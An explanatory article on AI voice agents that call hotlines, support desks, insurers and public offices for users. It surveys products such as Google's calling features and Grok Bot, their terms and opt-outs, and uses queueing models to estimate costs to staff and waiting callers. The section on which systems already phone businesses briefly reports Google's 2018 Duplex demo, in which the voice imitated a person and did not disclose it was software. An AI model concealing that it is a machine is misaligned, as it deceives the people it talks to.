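# AI agents that call on hotlines, support desks and public services staffed by people

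## What happens when an AI agent contacts a service staffed by people?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, email or a telephone. Many of the errands people give to agents involve contacting an organisation where a person has to answer, such as a restaurant, an insurer or a licensing office. Several consumer assistants now phone such places for their users. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse calls US restaurants, insurance providers and cable companies for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. A staffed service is any hotline, support desk, business line or public office whose capacity depends on the hours of the people who work there. The answering staff are the employees or volunteers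 who take the call. They are not the agent's users, and their employers mostly hired them to help human callers.

Researchers define "agent" differently. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them to achieve a goal, without a person directing each step. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) includes any language-model system with some autonomy and access to tools, even an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. If such a chatbot drafts a complaint and a person posts it, the chatbot is an agent under the wider definition but arguably not under the narrower one. A voice agent, an AI agent that holds spoken conversations, usually by telephone, meets both definitions.

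### A disputed phone bill, step by step

Suppose a mobile customer finds a $60 roaming charge for a trip she never took, and tells her AI assistant to get it removed. Gabriel and colleagues imagined a similar request, "get me a better mobile phone contract", which the agent handles entirely online. It collects offers from a comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch and cancels the old contract. A disputed charge may be harder to resolve this way, because someone at the phone company may have to decide whether to believe the customer.

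The agent starts by reading the bill and searching the company's website for a dispute form. A form would suit both sides, since the agent could fill it in immediately and the company could process it when staff were less busy. This company has only a help page and a phone number. Some products, such as Grok, place a call only after the user approves it, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*.

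When the agent calls, a recorded menu answers. Google's *Say hello to better phone calls*, an older post about software that transcribed such menus for Pixel phone owners, lists what a caller may have to do: press a number, say a word (such as "representative") or enter an account number. A voice agent has to recognise which of these is required, match the options to its task and send the right key tone or word. A wrong choice can send the call to the sales team, whose staff then spend a minute or two transferring it.

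The software then waits on hold, where it has to tell music and recorded apologies apart from a live voice. Google had a feature for this, Hold for Me, years before its assistant could also conduct the conversation. Its current calling product combines the older pieces. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, described how it uses one tool for the menu and another for the hold, then identifies itself as an AI assistant calling for a user when a person comes on the line. Disclosure means telling the other person this at or near the start of contact.

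The employee will ask for an account number and probably for proof of identity, perhaps a PIN or a code sent by text message. The agent has these details only if the customer shared them, and the company may refuse to discuss the account with anyone but the customer. In Google's product, the user can follow a live transcript and take over the conversation, so she could step in for the identity check and then leave again.

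If the employee agrees to cancel the charge, the agent should get a reference number before it hangs up. It then gives the customer a summary of the call, and some products also provide a transcript or recording. If the employee needs a week to investigate, the agent can call back. Call4me, a tool that lets ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants place calls, can schedule them up to 60 days ahead, according to Foroudian's promotional listing, *Call4me automates outbound phone calls*.

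When an AI agent calls about a dispute for a customer, the customer may spend only a minute typing, but the employee spends as long as if the customer had called, or longer if the agent is slow or lacks a detail. Using an agent therefore reduces the customer's effort without reducing the staff minutes per task.

### How a voice agent works

Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test suite for comparing them, calls the older design a cascade. It uses three models in sequence. The first turns the other person's speech into text, the second, a language model, decides what to do and what to reply, and the third turns the reply into speech. Each hand-over adds delay, and errors pass from one model to the next. If the first model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the language model will respond to the wrong number. The text also leaves out tone of voice and overlapping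 speech. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) lists this loss as a weakness, along with delay and errors.

A speech-to-speech system is built around a model that takes in and produces audio, so it can use a sigh or a hesitation that a transcript would leave out. But according to the same survey, developers see less of how the system reaches its decisions, particularly when one model also plans and operates the tools.

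Both designs have to detect when the other person has finished speaking, which engineers call endpointing, and handle interruptions, which they call barge-in. Poor endpointing either leaves a long silence or makes the machine talk over the employee, and both lengthen the call.

The model outputs only text or sound. To do anything else, it issues a tool call, a structured instruction that other software executes. In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language model inside a cascade against simulated callers, the model speaks first and introduces itself on outgoing calls. After each turn by the other side, it answers with speech, tool calls or both, and it may make up to ten tool calls in a row before the other side speaks again. It also hangs up with a tool call, and if that tool call fails, the conversation stays open. On a real phone line, the agent also needs a way to press keys. In June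 2026, xAI, the developer of Grok, added a page to its developer documentation on connecting voice agents to telephone networks and handling key tones, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-27)* (2026).

Speech makes the job somewhat harder for the model. *From Text to Voice* (2026) converted the requests in existing written tests of tool use into audio and compared the scores. On one test set, Qwen3-Omni had the smallest drop, at 1.8 points, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the largest, at 4.8. These drops are small, and newer models may have narrowed them. Ambiguous requests caused a large drop in scores even when they were written. For the customer with the roaming charge, a vague instruction such as "sort out my bill" may well waste more of the employee's time than a noisy phone line would.

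### Why the agent can wait

Human callers will wait only so long, because time on hold is time taken from their day. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they would spend only three minutes with an automated system before giving up. Parloa, which sells automated customer service, commissioned the poll, and it asked about patience with bots, which is not quite the same as patience with waiting on hold.

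An AI agent needs only a phone connection and a little computing to wait on hold for an hour, and a developer can leave the expensive language model idle until a voice comes on the line. Voximplant, a telephony company, charges $0.001 per 15 seconds for the connector that links Grok's voice agent to a call, or 24 cents an hour, not including the phone line and the model. A developer can also run a thousand copies of the same agent at once, holding on different lines or on the same one.

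Prices and usage allowances for AI phone calls reflect what a call costs the developer, but not the time of the employee who answers. *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that long calls use up part of subscribers' weekly allowance for Grok Bot, the agent version of Grok. According to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the product has 800,000 paid weekly users, and Elon Musk has called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, though he was referring to everything Grok Bot does, including phone calls. Some calls under an AI brand have also used human labour at the calling end. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) found that Meta had tested Muse calls made by call-centre workers.

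### Who is on the line, and who pays

The phone-bill call affects more than the agent and the employee who answers. The user wants her $60 back. The developer decides how long the agent holds, how often it redials and whether it discloses what it is. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an exchange between a person and an AI system always involves the developer as a third party, whose goals may or may not match the user's. The user can be legally responsible for calls even though the developer controls how the agent behaves, as PYMNTS reports is the case under Grok Bot's terms. The phone company pays for the support desk, and its employee has to handle whatever comes through. The call also affects the other customers in the queue, who had no part in the arrangement and will probably never hear of it.

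How much a call matters to the people who answer it depends on the kind of service. A call to a business, such as a restaurant or hardware shop, takes up the limited attention of someone who is often also serving customers in person. The business pays for that attention and usually wants calls because they bring bookings and sales.

A company pays for trained support staff but earns little from most calls, because the callers have already bought. It therefore has a reason to keep the support desk small and have software answer first, though a small desk also makes customers wait. SpaceXSI (2026), the company that now runs Grok Bot, says its support team handled a 175% rise in tickets without new hires by giving work to the agent, and resolved some tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30. Where software handles the easy cases, human staff become the scarce part of customer service, and California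 has legislated on that basis. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

Public offices have limited staff time, which taxpayers fund. They generally cannot turn away people with valid claims, and they rarely charge more at busy hours. Schmitz and colleagues write that many government services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal duties to keep overheads low. Сизов (2026) reports in *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has already named the DMV, the US state offices that license drivers, among the places Muse could call.

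People who call emergency and crisis lines need an operator or counsellor who is free immediately, and a caller can die if help is delayed. Taxpayers fund the emergency numbers, while charities and volunteers run many crisis lines. An agent set to redial every five minutes until somebody picks up is a nuisance to a restaurant but would be dangerous on a crisis line.

### Good for each user, and possibly bad for everyone

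The case for letting agents make these calls is strong. Scholars of public administration divide the burden of dealing with government into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs, and Schmitz and colleagues match each to things agents can do. An agent can work out which rules apply and whether its user is eligible, fill in the form, find the supporting documents and keep track of the deadline. It can also explain the case again to each new official and chase a decision after a rejection, which many people dread doing themselves. Customers of phone companies and insurers face the same burdens.

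In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco business founder and mother of twins says an agent booked an appointment with her electric company, sparing her several calls and about 40 minutes. She also got $250 back on purchases she would otherwise not have bothered to return. Hers is a single account. Google's own, older figure covers more people: Hold for Me, which only waited on hold, saved US Pixel owners more than 1.5 million minutes (25,000 hours) a month. Some people stand to gain more than time. A deaf person, someone with a severe stammer, a recent immigrant or a worker who cannot phone during office hours may get through to a service for the first time. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that keep eligible people from applying, and that a few maintain them on purpose. Part of any new demand will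 therefore come from people who were already entitled to the service.

The first problem is call volume. A person decides each time whether a complaint is worth a long wait on hold, whereas an agent follows a policy of phoning when there is no form, waiting in any queue, and redialing if the line drops. Each user would endorse that policy, and every copy of the agent follows it. Muse has more than 10 million users, though only paying subscribers can have it place calls. If one in a thousand people in a group of 10 million had an agent call each day, staff would face 10,000 calls a day from a single product.

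Precedents suggest that demand rises when requesting a service gets easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to earlier research cited by Schmitz and colleagues. The app was simple automation and held no conversations, so this precedent can't show how long an agent's calls last. Some calls by agents will also replace calls that users would have made themselves, and an agent that finds a web form can use it instead of calling. The risk comes from the additional calls, especially at services with no spare capacity. Schmitz and colleagues call such surges "agentic flooding" when they strain a government service.

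Rules that apply to one action at a time do not catch the problem. Gabriel and colleagues propose, as a starting point for oversight, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. But disputing a phone bill is legal, and so is each of the other 9,999 calls. Courts face a similar problem with vexatious litigants, who file one meritless claim after another. They have a right to file each claim, but together the claims can overwhelm a court. Schmitz and colleagues observe that the effort of filing has so far kept such litigants rare enough for courts to manage case by case.

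The customer with the roaming charge cannot solve this by giving up her $60. That would remove only one call from the queue, and the other agents would keep dialling. The developer can do more, because one change to the agent's policy changes what all of its copies do.

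## Which AI systems already phone businesses, and within what limits?

In May 2018, Google presented Duplex, software that phones restaurants and salons to make bookings for a user. At its developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of a call to a hair salon and another to a restaurant. In the recordings, the voice said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person and did not tell the employees that they were talking to software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that the finished product would identify itself. That has been its stated practice since then, but Google has also had to decide many other details, such as how often it may call the same shop.

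### Google's calls to local businesses

For several years Duplex did a few narrow jobs, reserving restaurant tables and checking opening hours. Android Authority reported that the Google executive Rose Yao considered the checks critical during the pandemic, when shops kept changing their hours. In 2024 Google also tried "Talk to a Live Rep", which called businesses, initially airlines, worked through their phone menus and alerted the user when an employee was available. Localogy's *Google Offers to Call Local Businesses For You (Again)* describes that experiment and calls Duplex defunct, but Google was still building on the Duplex technology.

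Google's next product, Ask for Me, began in January 2025 as an opt-in experiment. Users entered details of the service they needed, such as an oil change or a manicure, and Google phoned nearby businesses to ask about prices and free slots. Search Engine Land's *Google Search launches Ask for me* quotes Yao as saying that the test covered car repair shops and nail salons, and that users might face a waitlist because capacity was limited. That July, Google announced a similar feature for all Search users in the US, with higher limits for paying subscribers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How The Google Ask For Me Feature Works* (2025). In November, Google (2025) described a version that phones shops about products. A user searches for an item "near me", such as a toy, and answers a few questions about it. Google then phones relevant shops to ask whether they have it and whether there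 is a discount, and sends the user a summary by text or email.

One request can produce several calls. For a price check, Google phones multiple providers near the user, may give them the user's name, and emails the quotes after about half an hour, but it does not book anything. If Google phones five garages for a driver asking about new brakes, at least four of them will answer questions for a customer they never see. Garages expect such enquiries, and the driver could have phoned all five herself, but many people making their own calls would stop after two quotes.

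Delegating the call also removes a reason not to ask. Search Engine Roundtable quoted an early tester of Google's Ask for Me who submitted requests for two or three services "out of curiosity". He had heard nothing after four or five days, though another of his requests brought a quick reply. If Google did call businesses about the requests he made out of curiosity, their staff spent time on someone who had no plan to buy.

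Google has two ways to reduce this burden. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google ask for me search labs*, a copy of a report in The Verge, Google spokesperson Craig Ewer said that call quotas keep businesses from getting calls too often, and that Google can reuse an answer to help other users with similar requests. If 20 people ask what a garage charges for an oil change in the same week, and Google calls once and passes the answer to all 20, the garage spends less time on the phone than if each of them had called.

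Reusing the answer from one call for many customers is probably the best argument for an agent over human callers, since it saves time for both customers and businesses. It works only for facts that are the same for every customer, such as a price or closing time. The agent has to make a separate call to book a table or dispute a roaming charge, because these requests are specific to one customer. Shared answers also go out of date, so Google must decide how long to trust them. The company has not published the size of its quotas, how long it reuses an answer or how many calls it makes.

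### What a business can refuse

On its help page for businesses, Google commits to calling only to book appointments, check restaurant waiting times, confirm prices and availability, and ask about opening hours or items in demand. It records and monitors the calls, limits how many it makes for the same information, and avoids late nights and early mornings. Calls on behalf of customers are available only in the US, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google gives no reason on the page for excluding these states, but state restrictions on automated calls are a likely one.

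A business can opt out in two ways. The employee who answers can say "Please stop calling my business", or the owner can turn the calls off in the settings of the firm's Google profile. Search Engine Journal complained in February 2025 that opting out was somewhat complicated and required a verified profile. That is a fair criticism of the settings, but the spoken request needs no profile and gives the choice to the employee whose time the call takes. However, a hurried waiter could also use it to turn away bookings that the restaurant's owner wanted.

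Businesses have to opt out of Google's other calls separately. Google phones and texts businesses to confirm their details, under a live supervisor, and a business can turn this off in its profile settings. Google itself is the user in these calls, and the employee is in effect correcting Google's listings for free, although accurate listings help the business too. Google also sometimes phones a company to map its menu of recorded options. To prevent those calls, a business has to ring a number in California and leave a voicemail with its name and phone number. Even after opting out, it "may still occasionally get manual calls" about its details.

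When Google's Hold for Me feature is used, the software only waits on the line, while the phone app records the audio from the business and shows the user a transcript. The audio stays on the user's device unless she chooses to share it.

Shops and restaurants have published very little about how these calls go. The Verge expected some confusion when mechanics and nail salon owners answered. Most accounts since then come from users, who see a summary of the call and would not know if the agent had misheard the mechanic or kept a customer waiting at the counter.

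### Grok Bot and its terms

Google's price checks only collect information, but Grok Bot also negotiates. Elon Musk announced the calling feature on 25 October 2026, and it became more widely available in early November, according to *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026). On 3 November, technology content creator Peter Yang posted a video of the agent negotiating his Comcast internet bill. By his account, the agent spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell him extra services, cited a competitor's offer and asked for his approval before accepting the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year and getting a faster connection.

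This is one success that a user chose to publish, so it cannot show how often such calls work, but it does show how an agent changes the bargaining. Companies that offer better prices only to customers who phone and argue rely on most customers not bothering. An agent can turn down a third sales pitch as easily as the first, and its user can have it call again when the discount expires. Comcast might respond by offering the lower price online, which would spare its employees the call, or by ending such discounts for everyone.

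Grok Bot comes with subscriptions that cost $30, $100 or $200 a month. Calls draw on a weekly allowance, which is the closest thing to a cap on calling. The company had already reduced this allowance by early November because of costs. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reported on one user who ran out four days early. If the model becomes cheaper to run, the company can raise the allowance without asking the support desks that will answer the extra calls.

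Grok first called from temporary numbers. By 4 December, EconoTimes reported, calls could come from the user's own verified number, though only to numbers in the US. This may help with the identity check, because a phone company may recognise its customer's number. It also makes the agent's calls harder to filter, because the customer and her agent will both call from the same number. Requiring users to approve each call should also prevent the agent from redialling repeatedly while unattended.

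The *Grok Bot Terms* of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, make the user the "caller of record", solely responsible for obeying the laws on robocalls, caller ID and recording. An announcement on each call says that it comes from a virtual assistant acting for the user, who may not change or disable this message. The provider may record the call. Users may not make marketing or mass calls, impersonate anyone or try to reach emergency services.

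Users may also call only people "who have agreed to hear from" them, and must get any permission the law requires. It is unclear whether these rules allow the Comcast call, because a company that prints a support number on its bills invites customers to call but does not clearly invite their software to do so. By accepting the terms, subscribers explicitly agree that other people's Grok Bots may phone them in an AI-generated voice.

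If a call goes wrong, the user bears the consequences, even of actions she did not intend or expect. Hembree gives the example of an agent that is told to lower a bill and accepts a two-year contract. The provider accepts liability only for harm directly caused by its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the user must cover claims against the provider that arise from her calls. Hembree adds that a company's terms do not settle every question of liability. A restaurant that holds a table for a mistaken booking has no agreement with the provider, and might well want to complain to the company that built the agent.

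These terms protect staffed services less than Google's quotas do. Cursor reserves the right to honour opt-out requests and block numbers, but does not commit to doing either. The ban on mass calls applies to each customer separately, so it does not stop thousands of subscribers from ringing the same electricity company after a price rise.

Users can also get phone service for an agent elsewhere. Bland, which sells AI phone calls to developers, publishes instructions that users can paste into Grok Bot to have it open a Bland account. The user passes on a verification code and, on the paid plan, approves the first month's charge. Grok Bot can then place calls through Bland, at first from a shared number. Cursor's terms arguably still cover these calls, but the calls may not include Grok's own fixed announcement. Customers who want to build their own agent can use xAI's *Grok Voice Agent Builder*,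 which requires no programming, includes a free phone number and costs $0.05 a minute. Pine's *Can an AI Call Customer Service for You?* advertises a rival consumer service, an agent that cancels subscriptions, disputes charges and negotiates lower rates by phone.

### Agents that phone health insurers

The longest-running conflict over such calls seems to be in American health care, where the callers are mostly businesses. Before treating a patient, a medical practice checks what the insurance plan covers. Many treatments also need prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval, and afterwards the practice may have to chase an unpaid claim. Elion's 2024 product directory, *Payer-Facing AI Phone Calls* ("payer" means insurer), already lists all of these as jobs for voice agents, along with appeals against refused claims.

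Health Harbor, one of the vendors, advertises more than 3,000 fully automated calls a day to insurers that cover about half of US plans, and claims that its automated results are 90% accurate. If the errors were spread evenly over the calls, about 300 calls a day would produce a wrong result, and a practice that noticed would have to call the insurer again. The company also sells a more limited service in which software works through the menu and waits on hold, which Health Harbor estimates takes 15 minutes to an hour, then passes the call to an employee of the practice. The insurer's employee then talks to a person and should notice little difference from an ordinary call.

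Follow-up calls are harder to defend. Insurers take different lengths of time to decide on an authorisation, so a practice's staff may wait on hold on several days in a row only to hear that there is no decision. Infinitus sells agents that call back at a set frequency until the insurer decides. This clearly helps the practice, but every call made before the decision takes up an insurance employee's time. Insurers could avoid many of these calls by deciding faster or by posting the status of each request where software could read it.

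Some insurers have apparently started to refuse AI callers. Stedi, which sells electronic insurance checks, wrote in November 2025 that AI calls were flooding insurers, and that some insurers limited the number of questions per call or hung up when they heard an AI voice. Infinitus also reports refusals, which it blames on competitors whose agents are little more than a general-purpose language model connected to a phone line. It argues that these agents' calls drag on, and that when dozens of them ring the same call centre, they tie up the lines and delay other callers. Infinitus says insurers do not block its own agents.

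Both companies gain from telling customers about the restrictions, since Stedi offers an alternative to phoning and Infinitus presents itself as the vendor that gets through. No known insurer notice confirms the restrictions or shows how many calls they affect. Still, the two accounts agree on the main point, which is awkward for Infinitus to volunteer because it is telling potential buyers that the people who answer its calls may not want the product.

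The vendors' proposed remedies are sensible, whatever their motives. Stedi recommends that medical practices first run an electronic eligibility check, which usually returns a patient's coverage and share of the costs within seconds. They would then phone the insurer only for missing details, such as whether the plan pays for a doula (a non-medical birth companion). SuperDial, another vendor, says it tells insurers how many calls to expect, warns them of changes and always calls from stable numbers they can identify. Insurers can use that information to plan their staffing or to object. A nail salon has no comparable way to negotiate with Google or SpaceXSI over the calls it receives.

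Some of these calls replace ones that people already made. According to Stedi, voice agents are winning the work from outsourcing firms, whose employees used to make such calls by hand. Repeated status checks are more likely to be additional, but vendors do not publish how many calls are new.

### The limits compared

| | Google's calls to local businesses | Grok Bot | Agents that phone insurers |
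|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted recipients | US businesses outside five states, for a fixed list of purposes | People at US numbers who have agreed to hear from the user; no emergency services | Health insurers' call centres |
| Disclosure | Opens as an automated system calling from Google | Fixed announcement as a virtual assistant acting for the user | No common published practice |
| Caps | Unpublished quotas; limits on repeat calls and on calls at night | Weekly usage allowance; no mass calls by one customer | Some insurers limit questions per call, according to Stedi |
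| Opt-out | By telling the caller, or in profile settings | At the provider's discretion | Some insurers refuse AI calls, according to Infinitus |
| Recording | Google records and monitors calls | The provider may record calls | Depends on the vendor |
| Liability | Not covered on Google's help pages | The user, under the terms | Depends on the contract |

Google limits how many calls each business receives from its AI, so the quota should hold even if a thousand users ask about the same shop. Grok Bot limits how much each subscriber uses, so the number of calls a business gets can rise with the number of subscribers. Only a per-business limit protects staff from being overloaded when many users each make a reasonable number of requests.

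Google's quota covers only Google's own calls. A restaurant that has told Google to stop may still get calls from Grok Bot, Muse and Pine, and would have to refuse each of them separately. Developers set these limits themselves and can change them quickly. Grok, for example, switched from temporary numbers to users' own numbers within six weeks of Musk's announcement.

It is unknown how many calls agents make within these limits. Neither Google nor SpaceXSI has published how many calls its agents make or how many hours of employees' time they take. Grok Bot's user numbers are a poor guide, since most of what the product does needs no phone. The consumers who praised agents to CBS News could describe only their own side of the calls. Restaurants and support desks could count the calls themselves if every agent announced itself in a form their phone systems could log.

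## What does one more machine call cost staff and the people waiting?

When an AI agent calls, the service pays its employee for the minutes the call takes, and the people further back in the line wait longer. Economists call this extra waiting a queue externality, because the caller who causes it does not bear it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of staff who review cases that software passes to them, separates the same two effects. It includes a fixed labour cost for each case and a running backlog cost that at least doubles when the backlog doubles.

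### The price of a staff minute

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is a useful example because official watchdogs publish a lot about its phone lines. Its employees answered more than 28 million of the more than 68 million calls attempted in fiscal year 2025, according to *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

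IRS phone staff started on less than $37,000 a year in early 2022, according to union figures in *Hello, Is Anyone There?*, a post by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the agency. Over 2,080 paid hours, that comes to about 30 cents a minute, or $1.80 for a six-minute call. The full cost is higher because the IRS also pays for benefits, training, supervisors and the time between calls. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration pointed out in a 2019 audit that the agency's main phone measure, "level of service", leaves out the cost of answering.

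Many tax calls last longer than six minutes. TIGTA listened to 200 recordings and found that calls with at least one hold had more than nine minutes of hold time on average. Employees typically spend that time looking into the caller's case. At starting wages, those nine minutes cost the IRS about $2.70, whether the caller is a person or a machine.

These amounts are small for one call. But if agents made 10,000 calls a day at six minutes each, they would take up 1,000 staff hours, equal to the full eight-hour shifts of 125 people with no breaks between calls. An agent takes no extra staff time if it only replaces a call its user would have made anyway and is no slower than the user would have been.

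### Why waits grow faster than calls

The other cost depends on how busy the line already is. Call centres have long estimated waits with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. Take a desk with ten employees who need six minutes per call on average, so that together they can handle 100 calls an hour. The formula for the mean wait is:

mean wait = C ÷ (capacity − calls arriving)

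C is the probability that a caller finds all ten employees busy. It depends on the workload *a*, the average number of employees needed to keep up with the calls, which is 9 at 90 calls an hour. For ten employees, C = X ÷ (X + the sum of *a*^k/k! for k from 0 to 9), where X = (*a*^10/10!) × 10/(10 − *a*).

At 90 calls an hour, C, the chance that a caller has to wait, is 0.67. The desk has room for 10 more calls an hour, so the mean wait is 0.67/10 = 0.067 hours, or 4 minutes. At 98 calls an hour, C rises to only 0.93, but the spare capacity falls to 2 calls an hour and the mean wait rises to 28 minutes. The wait grows because calls arrive in random bunches, and staff need spare capacity to clear them.

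| Calls an hour | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Waiting added for others by one more call each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 90 | 67% | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95 | 83% | 10 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| 98 | 93% | 28 minutes | 49 hours |

The last column shows the queue externality, which is the total waiting time that one more call adds for other callers. At 95 calls an hour, one more call each hour raises the mean wait by about three minutes, or 4.7 hours across 95 people. The additional caller waits 13 minutes and uses six minutes of staff time. At a desk that is idle half the time, the same call would also take six minutes of staff time but would delay the other callers by seconds.

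The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and independently, that their lengths vary randomly around the average, that staff answer calls in the order they arrive and that nobody hangs up. It gives long-run averages. At 98 calls an hour, the desk would have to run without a break for several days before waits settled near 28 minutes, so average waits at a helpline that closes every evening would be shorter than the bottom row shows.

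AI agents could easily break the assumption of independent arrivals. If thousands of copies dial when the lines open, or on the morning after a price rise, waits will be longer than the formula predicts. But a developer could have agents call at quiet times, which would reduce the externality without giving up the task. On the IRS's main lines, the level of service ranged from 92% in January 2024 to 48% that June, according to TIGTA (2025). The National Taxpayer Advocate advises people to call from Wednesday to Friday, because Mondays and Tuesdays are busiest. An agent can nearly always follow this advice, even though a worker with one free morning may be unable to.

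### People hang up and machines do not

If 100 or more calls an hour reach the ten-person desk, Erlang C gives no finite waiting time, because the queue keeps growing. On real helplines, people give up. A newer formula, Erlang-A, accounts for this by setting a random limit on how long each caller will wait before they hang up and don't call back. These hang-ups stop the queue from growing without limit, even when there are too few staff.

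AI agents don't need to hang up when the wait is long. Suppose a desk can answer 100 calls an hour and 100 people an hour call it, willing to wait 20 minutes on average, with patience that varies as in the Erlang-A model. If agents call too, then leaving aside random bunching and repeat calls, the wait grows until enough people give up to bring the load back to 100 calls an hour. With 20 agent calls an hour, the wait settles at about 4.5 minutes and 80 people an hour get through. With 60 agent calls, the wait reaches 18 minutes and 40 people get through. With 90, the wait is 46 minutes, only 10 people get through, and machines make up about 70% of the line. With 100, no people get through.

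The agents in this example behave acceptably. Each calls once, waits its turn and takes six minutes. They displace people only because people give up waiting sooner.

People who give up may also call again. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies Missouri's phone line for food aid applicants. To receive aid, they must complete an interview, usually by phone, within 30 days. Three applicants who sued the state or later joined the case described calling repeatedly, in one instance ten times in three days. About half of all denials in Missouri were procedural, meaning that the applicant had missed a step such as the interview and may have been eligible. A federal judge found that the state had violated the applicants' right to due process.

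In Daw and colleagues' model, callers who hang up can call back within hours or after several days, adding to later demand. They show that using the Erlang-A queueing model to staff such a line leaves it with too few people, because Erlang-A assumes that callers who hang up never call back. Missouri had 200 to 300 employees for calls and other tasks, but had estimated that it needed more than 400 on calls alone to answer 80% within two minutes. The data were collected before AI agents could make such calls, so they don't directly measure the agents' effect. But if AI agents lengthened the queue and more applicants hung up, most of those applicants would call again within days.

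### Waiting as a price

Even when a phone line is free, callers spend time waiting. The economic study of such queues goes back to a 1969 paper by Pinhas Naor, which *Dynamic Market Design* (2026) credits with founding rational queueing theory. In Naor's model, people see the length of a queue when they arrive and decide whether to join. Each person weighs the value of the service to her against her own waiting time, but ignores the delay she will cause those who come after. The queue therefore grows longer than is best for customers as a group. Naor showed that a suitable entrance toll corrects this by making each person take account of the delay she causes.

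Phone lines rarely charge a toll and callers usually cannot see the queue, so waiting limits how many people use them. In 1971, Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman argued that waiting can steer a free public service towards the poor without a means test, because people with high wages will pay for a faster alternative, while people whose time is worth little in money will use the slow service.

Yoram Barzel argued in 1974 that when something valuable is free, people queue until the time they spend uses up much of its value to them. Someone would receive a money price, but nobody gains the hour a caller spends on hold. Barzel added that poorer people do not always get the good, since richer people may want it enough to wait longer. *Cued to Queue* (2025) models such lines as "waiting-line auctions", in which people bid for a good with their time.

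All of these theories assume that callers lose something by waiting. If the customer with the $60 roaming charge values her time at $20 an hour, she should give up after three hours, even if she is certain to get the refund. At Voximplant's 24 cents an hour, her agent could wait 250 hours before connection charges reached $60, so it will outlast any human caller even with the other costs added. A 50-cent overcharge, too small to justify a person's time on hold, also becomes worth pursuing.

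People without an agent still have to wait, and they wait longer because the agents' calls lengthen the line. This reverses the effect that Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman hoped for. A retired person with plenty of time and little money used to have an advantage in a phone queue, but now the advantage goes to whoever pays $20 or $30 a month for a subscription.

Waiting was never a very good way to ration help, though. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that burdens such as missed interviews keep eligible people from getting help, so a long line does not reliably select those with the greatest need. If every caller had an agent, nobody would have to spend an hour on hold, which would be a real gain. But staff could still take only 100 calls an hour, and how long callers were willing to wait would no longer indicate which calls mattered. Offices that take written requests lose a similar signal,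 the effort people put into writing.

Some services already offer to call people back, which lets callers keep their place in line without staying on the phone, as an AI agent would, but without a subscription. Callbacks don't increase the number of calls staff can answer, though. According to the Associated Press, Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, told Congress in 2022 that if the IRS could answer only 32 million calls a year, callbacks would not help with the other 250 million.

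### The firm that sold places in the IRS queue

The IRS has already dealt with machines that wait on hold, though they were much simpler than AI agents. A company called enQ offered to wait on hold for people who needed the IRS or the Social Security Administration. When enQ was new, *On Hold with the IRS?* in The Trusted Professional described the company's own staff as doing the waiting. By 2021, enQ was using bots to call various IRS lines and wait in the queues. A subscriber who called enQ could take over a bot's place near the front and do the talking.

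Most subscribers were tax professionals, who paid up to $300 a month or $1,000 a year. Many wanted to reach the Practitioner Priority Service, a line the IRS reserves for them. Accounting Today's *IRS aims to eliminate 'line-cutting' on Practitioner Priority Service* reports that the share of calls answered on that line fell from 78.3% in fiscal year 2019 to 28.0% in 2021. Across all its lines, the IRS answered 11% of a record 282 million calls in 2021.

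Tax professionals disagreed about enQ. E. Martin Davidoff, whose firm paid it more than $5,000 a year, told the Associated Press that it saved hours of waiting every day. Robert Nassau, who runs a law school clinic for low-income taxpayers, thought his students might be taking a couple of days longer to reach the IRS because of the bots, though he could not be certain. In the Los Angeles Times piece *The IRS can't handle taxpayers' calls*, accountant Arturo Pedroza worried that clients would leave him for a firm that subscribed. He thought enQ was "making a problem worse" but was considering subscribing.

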